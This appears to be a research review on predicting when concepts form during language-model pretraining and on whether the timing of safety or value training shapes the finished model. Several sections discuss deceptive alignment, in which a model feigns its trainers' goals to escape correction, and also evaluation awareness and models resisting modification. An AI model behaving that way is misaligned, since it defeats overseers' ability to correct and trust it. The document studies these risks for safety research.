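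Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. According to a Swedish news summary, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR gives a range of roughly four to ten for this ratio, depending on how one fits the trend.

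Suppose someone in 2025 had expected a concept to form once the loss fell by another 0.05. That drop would take more than two years at the old rate but less than four months at the new one. The forecast about loss could still be right, but a date calculated from the old rate would be far too late.

The new rate may be no safer to extrapolate. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated research all at once. If so, part of the fall is a one-off catch-up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) judged candidate trends by how well each predicted data withheld from the fit, and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. This method helps guard against choosing an overly flexible curve, but past data cannot reveal a future break in the trend.

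Loss also tracks capability less closely than a simple threshold requires. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being released almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from training after pretraining. Since early 2026 the mismatch has been in the opposite direction. Techkoll reports that METR sees no matching break in its own capability index or in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Three METR researchers suggest, only as a hypothesis, that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, an ability that could improve benchmark scores without much change in loss.

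Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated that the Epoch index rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed base-model loss among 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. This was about half the rate at which the best open models improved overall. A capability that first appears at one loss this year could therefore appear at a higher loss next year. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, likewise says that pretraining loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but is not affected by the reinforcement learning that follows.

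Pretraining loss may be a better predictor of when concept representations form, because many of them form during pretraining. But o3's remarks about being tested became more common during reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not measure.

Loss per token is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers the loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 130, a loss of 1.0 per token for the first corresponds to 0.77 for the second. Measuring loss per character on the same text solves this.

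In a passage that Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki predicts transformative new capabilities when OpenAI's measure reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, but adds, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". Pachocki also expects models' awareness of evaluation and training to increase further. That forecast concerns a safety-relevant concept, but it is too vague to score because Pachocki specifies neither a test of awareness nor the size of the increase.

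### Patterns found afterwards and forecasts made in advance

Finding a signal that preceded a known event is much easier than predicting an unknown one. A researcher with a complete training run can try several definitions of a peak, layers and thresholds, and some combination will probably give a signal that precedes the capability. Withholding data from the fit is a stronger test, but if the withheld models already exist, the researcher may know roughly how they performed and choose the task or method accordingly.

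| Method | What it forecasts | How researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | Model size or training step for an ability | Found the threshold in models that had crossed it |
| Fine-tuning small models | Compute at which an ability appears | Predicted larger models that already existed |
| Co-occurrence counts | Amount of text before a factual relation becomes linear | Found the threshold in existing models |
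| Local learning coefficient | No specific concept or date | Divided completed runs into stages |
| Concept Energy | Lead over a rise in probe selectivity | Compared dates within completed runs |
| Scaling laws for probes | Probe error in a larger model | Predicted larger models that already existed |

The two methods that withheld larger models have the best claim to being predictive. Both concern model size, and only the scaling laws for probes include safety-relevant concepts. These laws predict gradual improvement in concepts that small models already represent, but they do not predict when a linked capability will appear. None of the six methods has forecast how far ahead of a capability a safety-relevant concept would form before the model existed.

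### A fair test

Researchers would begin such a test by registering a dated forecast before training starts. For deception, the concept could be whether a speaker believes what they are saying, and the linked capability could be keeping a false story consistent under questioning. The forecast would include a numerical estimate of when each will appear. For example, it could be that a probe will detect the concept after 40 billion tokens, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 20 and 80 billion, and that the capability will follow after four times as much training.

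The researchers would have to fix the measurements at the same time. For the concept, they would fix the test sentences, the number of labels, the choice of layer, the control task and the score that counts as an onset. The true and deceptive examples should share the same words, and the probe should have to work on a type of deception missing from its training examples. For the capability, researchers should record a smooth score as well as outright success. They should also try fine-tuning and steering, because ordinary prompts can fail to bring out an ability long after a network has it, which could make the concept's lead over the capability look longer than it was.

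A forecast should also be compared with simple baselines. One assumes that the concept forms after the same number of tokens as in the previous model, another after the same share of training, and a third at the same loss. A method that cannot beat these has little value. Any alarm that a concept is about to form should be based only on the checkpoints available at that point, and the score should count false alarms as well as missed onsets.

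Researchers would need to test a method on more than one concept, because random guessing about which of two events came first would be right half the time. Ten independent random guesses would include at least nine right answers only about 1% of the time. Concepts in the same model are not independent, so researchers would need more than ten, preferably across several training runs.

A first trial could use open models and harmless pairs of concept and capability, such as the truth of a statement and the ability to recall related facts. Ai2's Olmicro has closely spaced checkpoints, and some of the K2-Horizon models share their data and recipe across sizes. Testing for convincing deception would probably require a frontier model, so its developer would have to be willing to save extra checkpoints. If the forecast were too sensitive to publish, the developer could give it to an outside evaluator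 before training and release it later.

A forecast should give the warning time in hours or days as well as in training steps. In Pythia-410M, behaviour changed about 2.2 billion tokens after the Concept Energy peak for verb agreement. A run that processed 10 trillion tokens in 60 days would get through that many in about 19 minutes. To act on such a short warning, overseers would need an automatic test and the authority to pause the run when the test detected the peak.

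## Whether the time at which a concept is learned changes the finished model

A warning that a concept is forming is most useful if overseers can still influence how the model turns out. One argument in AI safety is that whether a model learns about its goals before or after it learns about its own training could determine whether it shares its developers' aims or only appears to. Researchers have not tested this argument directly, but they have trained models on similar safety-related text at different times, and some of the finished models behave differently.

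### The argument from order

A model might pick up a goal its developers did not intend, and then learn that it is in training. It may work out that training would change this goal if it behaved badly, and so behave well to keep it. Evan Hubinger and colleagues named this deceptive alignment in 2019. Training does not correct good behaviour, so the unintended goal could survive until the model has a chance to act on it. A model that already had the intended goal when it learned about its training would have no other goal to protect.

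In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger says researchers understand too little about which models training tends to produce, so he considers two cases. In the first, high path dependence, the finished model depends strongly on the order of events during training, while in the second, low path dependence, training produces much the same model whichever path it takes.

In the high case, the model starts with proxies, which are rough substitutes for the intended goal. Training improves the proxies and the model's knowledge of the world together, but the model learns about the training process before its proxies become accurate. Pretending to have the intended goal then improves performance far more than correcting the proxies one at a time, which brings only small gains, because a model that pretends starts to use everything it has learned about what its trainers want. *Distillation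 of how likely is deceptive alignment*, a summary of the argument, calls these claims "somewhat speculative".

In the low case, order makes no difference, and Hubinger argues that training would favour deceptive models because they are simpler. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives a related reason: a very wide variety of goals would lead a model to perform well in training if doing so is a good way to gain power. Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at 25% if developers use standard methods to train goal-directed AI that is sophisticated enough to scheme.

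In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, Wheaton expects pretraining on human text to teach a model what its trainers want before it pursues goals of its own. In a forum reply, Wheaton says that deception would require the model to become goal-directed before it understood the intended goal. It would also need long-term goals and situational awareness by about the time it understood that goal. If the understanding comes first, training can point the model straight at the intended goal.

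| Premise | Needed for | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The route through training affects the finished model | Both arguments from order | Some support from experiments on timing |
| The model understands the intended goal early | The case against deception | Probes read moral context within 0.3% of pretraining in OLMo-2 1B |
| The model knows about its training before it has the intended goal | The case for deception | Some base models can tell tests from real use, but nobody has dated this relative to their goals |
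| Pretending improves performance faster than correcting the goal | The case for deception | Untested |
| A model that understands the intended goal will adopt it | The case against deception | Untested |

The two sides disagree most about the step from understanding a goal to having it. Even a deceptive model has to understand what its trainers want, or it could not pretend to want the same thing. Evidence that moral concepts form early therefore supports only the part of Wheaton's case about understanding. More precise dates for when concepts form would not settle the rest, which depends on when a model acquires a goal, and that is much harder to measure.

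### Starting safety training at different points

Maini and colleagues (2025) built safety training into pretraining from the first token. They had another language model rewrite harmful web text to keep the facts but explain the dangers. They turned the most harmful examples into conversations where an assistant refuses a request. They also scattered a warning tag through harmful text so that the model would learn to predict the tag near such content. The resulting models were much more robust after fine-tuning on harmless data.

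Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, used the same altered text but varied when it first appeared. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and synthetic text. They introduced the altered text at the start, after 20% of training (120 billion tokens), after 60% (360 billion tokens) or never. Each model saw only safe text until the altered text was introduced.

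Sam and colleagues measured how often each model complied with harmful requests after pretraining, after instruction tuning that included safety examples, and after one further pass through a set of school mathematics problems. They also attacked each model with strings of characters optimised to make it comply.

Every model generated text in two ways. Ordinary generation sampled each token from the ten most probable. Guided generation, called SafeBeam, kept ten candidate continuations and discarded the half most likely to lead to the warning tag. The table gives the start time that produced the safest behaviour.

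| Test | Ordinary generation | Guided generation |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After the mathematics problems | 20% | 0% |
| Optimised attack strings | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

The clearest differences appeared after the mathematics training. Sam and colleagues suggest that safety lasts longer when a model first trains on ordinary safe text. Guided generation probably benefits from starting early because the model has more time to learn what the warning tag is associated with, but this doesn't explain why the pattern reversed with the attack strings.

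Starting earlier did little to reduce helpfulness. Models that started earlier complied slightly more often with harmless requests under ordinary generation. With guided generation, they refused slightly more often but gave more helpful answers when they complied.

The size of the safety effects is harder to judge. The paper shows the rates only in charts, with scales that run to about 6% after instruction tuning and 60% after the mathematics problems. The error bands for ordinary generation cover repeated sampling from the same model but not repeated pretraining, so some of the differences between start times could be due to chance variation between runs.

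Sam and colleagues also trained linear probes to separate safe from harmful web text. In the last layer, the probes did best on the model that had seen the altered text and the warning tags from the start, but all the pretrained models had an AUC between roughly 0.78 and 0.82. The model with the best probe score was not the safest in ordinary generation, so probe scores are a poor substitute for testing behaviour.

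The start times are too far apart to show whether starting while a concept is still forming makes a difference. In other models, probes and persona vectors detected safety-relevant concepts within the first 21 billion tokens. If these models were similar, such concepts formed after the 0% start but long before the 20% start. The delayed models had also been trained only on safe text until their start times, so the study does not show what happens when a model learns harmful behaviour first.

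### Text about how an AI should behave

Other experiments vary the point in training at which a model reads about how AI systems behave or what they value. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. They added synthetic articles, stories and papers in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and behave well or badly. They then asked the models to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios.

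The pretrained model chose the bad action 45% of the time when trained without synthetic stories. Adding stories of good behaviour throughout training, at about 1% of the text, cut this to 9%, and adding stories of bad behaviour raised it to 51%. On questions about scenarios that the stories did not cover, the good stories cut the rate from 40% to 6%, while the bad ones made no difference.

Tice and colleagues also tried adding the text only in the last 9% or the last 1% of training. Before instruction tuning, adding the text later had a larger effect. After instruction tuning, the model trained on good stories throughout chose badly 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the model trained on them only in the last 1%. Each condition had only one training run, so a two-point gap is weak evidence of a difference.

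When text about bad behaviour was included throughout training, models chose the bad action less often after instruction tuning than models given no added text. When the text was included only near the end, it could cause a lasting increase in bad choices. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure makes bad behaviour easier for later training to target. That would be a reason to leave harmful concepts in early training, but they have not tested the explanation.

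Tice and colleagues connect their work to deceptive alignment. A model that enters post-training with values close to the intended ones might be less likely to acquire another goal and protect it. They leave that question to future work.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, controlled the amount of text more carefully. They wrote a constitution (a list of values for an AI assistant) and used another model to write comments in the assistant's voice on about 10% of the pretraining documents. The comments averaged 53 tokens. One model with three billion parameters was trained on the comments throughout 500 billion tokens of training, another on the same comments only in the final stage, and a third on them at both times. All the models then had the same post-training.

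Early comments affected the model's values more than late ones did. In moral dilemmas unlike anything in the comments, the model with early comments made risky choices 19 percentage points less often than the model with late comments. It also scored 14 points higher on hard questions about the constitution. For resistance to jailbreaks, late comments alone worked at least as well as early ones. The model that saw the comments at both times did well on values and on jailbreaks.

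The difference in values hardly showed before post-training. On the full set of constitution questions, the pretrained model with early comments scored 52.1% and the model without comments scored 49.3%, a gap that could be due to chance. After post-training, they scored 66.7% and 55.2%. The advantage in the dilemmas appeared only when the post-training answers used the same voice and values as the comments.

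One exception bears on deceptive alignment. In dilemmas about resisting human attempts to modify the AI, the model without any comments made the fewest risky choices. The smaller categories of dilemma have few questions, so this may be noise. It could also mean that a model that acquires values early is more inclined to defend them, which would be a problem if the values were wrong.

### Stage, amount and recency

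An early start could help because the model reads the text while the relevant concepts are forming, or because it reads more of the text in total. A late start could help because the model has read the text more recently when researchers test it. The table shows how well the designs separate these explanations. It includes one music experiment from *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (Feng, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026).

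| Study | What varied | Same amount of text? | Which models saw it most recently? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam and colleagues | Start at 0%, 20% or 60% | No, early starts saw more | No difference, since it continued to the end |
| Tice and colleagues | Throughout, last 9% or last 1% | No, 11 times as much throughout | Those that saw it in the last 1% |
| Minder and colleagues | Throughout, final stage or both | Yes, for throughout against final stage | Those that saw it in the final stage |
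| Feng and colleagues | Share used in pretraining instead of post-training | Yes | Those that saw it in post-training |

Sam and colleagues say they kept the underlying data fixed and varied only the timing, but models that started on the altered text earlier also trained on it for longer. If the altered text made up a constant share of training, the model that started at 60% trained on only 40% as much of it as the model that started at 0%. The 60% model was still safer in ordinary generation after pretraining, so the amount of altered text cannot explain that result. Recency is a plausible reason why Tice and colleagues got nearly the full effect from a small amount of late text.

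In the experiment by Minder and colleagues, early comments changed the model's values more than late ones, and neither the amount of comments nor their recency can explain the difference. But the late comments were packed much more densely and came during the cooldown, when the training program shrinks its updates. The late model may have learned less from them for those reasons rather than because it had missed an important stage.

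Feng and colleagues divided a fixed set of music texts between pretraining and post-training in different proportions, so that every model saw each text once. They then fine-tuned the models on chemistry. Models that saw more of the music texts in pretraining were worse at predicting music texts right after post-training but better at it after the chemistry fine-tuning. If recency determined what the models retained, they would have been worse after the chemistry too. The models had only 135 million parameters, and predicting music texts may have little in common with keeping values.

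In these experiments, data introduced early also tends to be spread out among other text. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), from a team at DatologyAI, mixed specialist text into pretraining from the start and got better models after fine-tuning on the same text. The team's explanation is that the surrounding general text keeps the model from memorising the specialist examples. Small specialist datasets worked better when introduced later in pretraining. Both findings could occur without a special period in which concepts form.

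Relearning is another possible explanation. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that models adapt faster to a kind of text they have already been fine-tuned on, and faster still if the earlier round was longer. In the experiments on safety and values, post-training also included safety examples. Early text may simply have helped the models learn from those examples, which would fit Minder and colleagues' finding that the advantage appeared late.

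In a better test, researchers would insert the same block of text into copies of one training run before a concept's onset, just after it and much later. They would keep the size of the updates and the mix of surrounding text the same each time. To control for recency, they would test every copy after the same amount of further training and compare it with a copy trained for just as long without the block. If only the block near the onset had a lasting effect, the stage of training would be the likely cause. Existing experiments are far from this design. Reblitz-Richardson's fine-tuning from step 1,000, for example, varied the kind of text but not when it was introduced.

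### How easily later training overrides earlier lessons

Later training may undo the effects of early lessons. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, studied this with models of up to 110 billion parameters that assign crews to trading runs. After pretraining, they trained some models on 190 million tokens about AI dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and others on text about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives lead to the same choice.

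When the motives later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time if it had read about the charter, and chose profit 92% of the time if it had read about profit. Identical fine-tuning had produced opposite behaviour, as expected if path dependence is high. But when Baines and colleagues replaced just 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit, the charter model followed the charter 13% of the time, though in conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

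The method of later training mattered too. In another model, reading about the charter raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when the model then learned by imitating examples, but by only 8 points when it then learned by reinforcement without written reasoning.

It is unclear whether order matters more or less in larger models. In the moral dilemmas, early comments had a 19-point advantage in the larger models that Minder and colleagues trained, but only about a 4-point advantage in models with 1.7 billion parameters. The larger models also trained on five times as much text, so size may not be the reason. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) suggests instead that order matters less in larger models. It reports that models with plenty of capacity recover from harmful early learning even when little or none of the later training data is mixed in from the start.

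The trading experiment resembles the situation in the argument about deception, because the training examples fit both the intended motive and another one. A few examples that distinguished the two motives were enough to change the model's behaviour. Such examples might not work on a deceptively aligned model, which would recognise the choice its trainers wanted and make it, so training would have nothing to correct.
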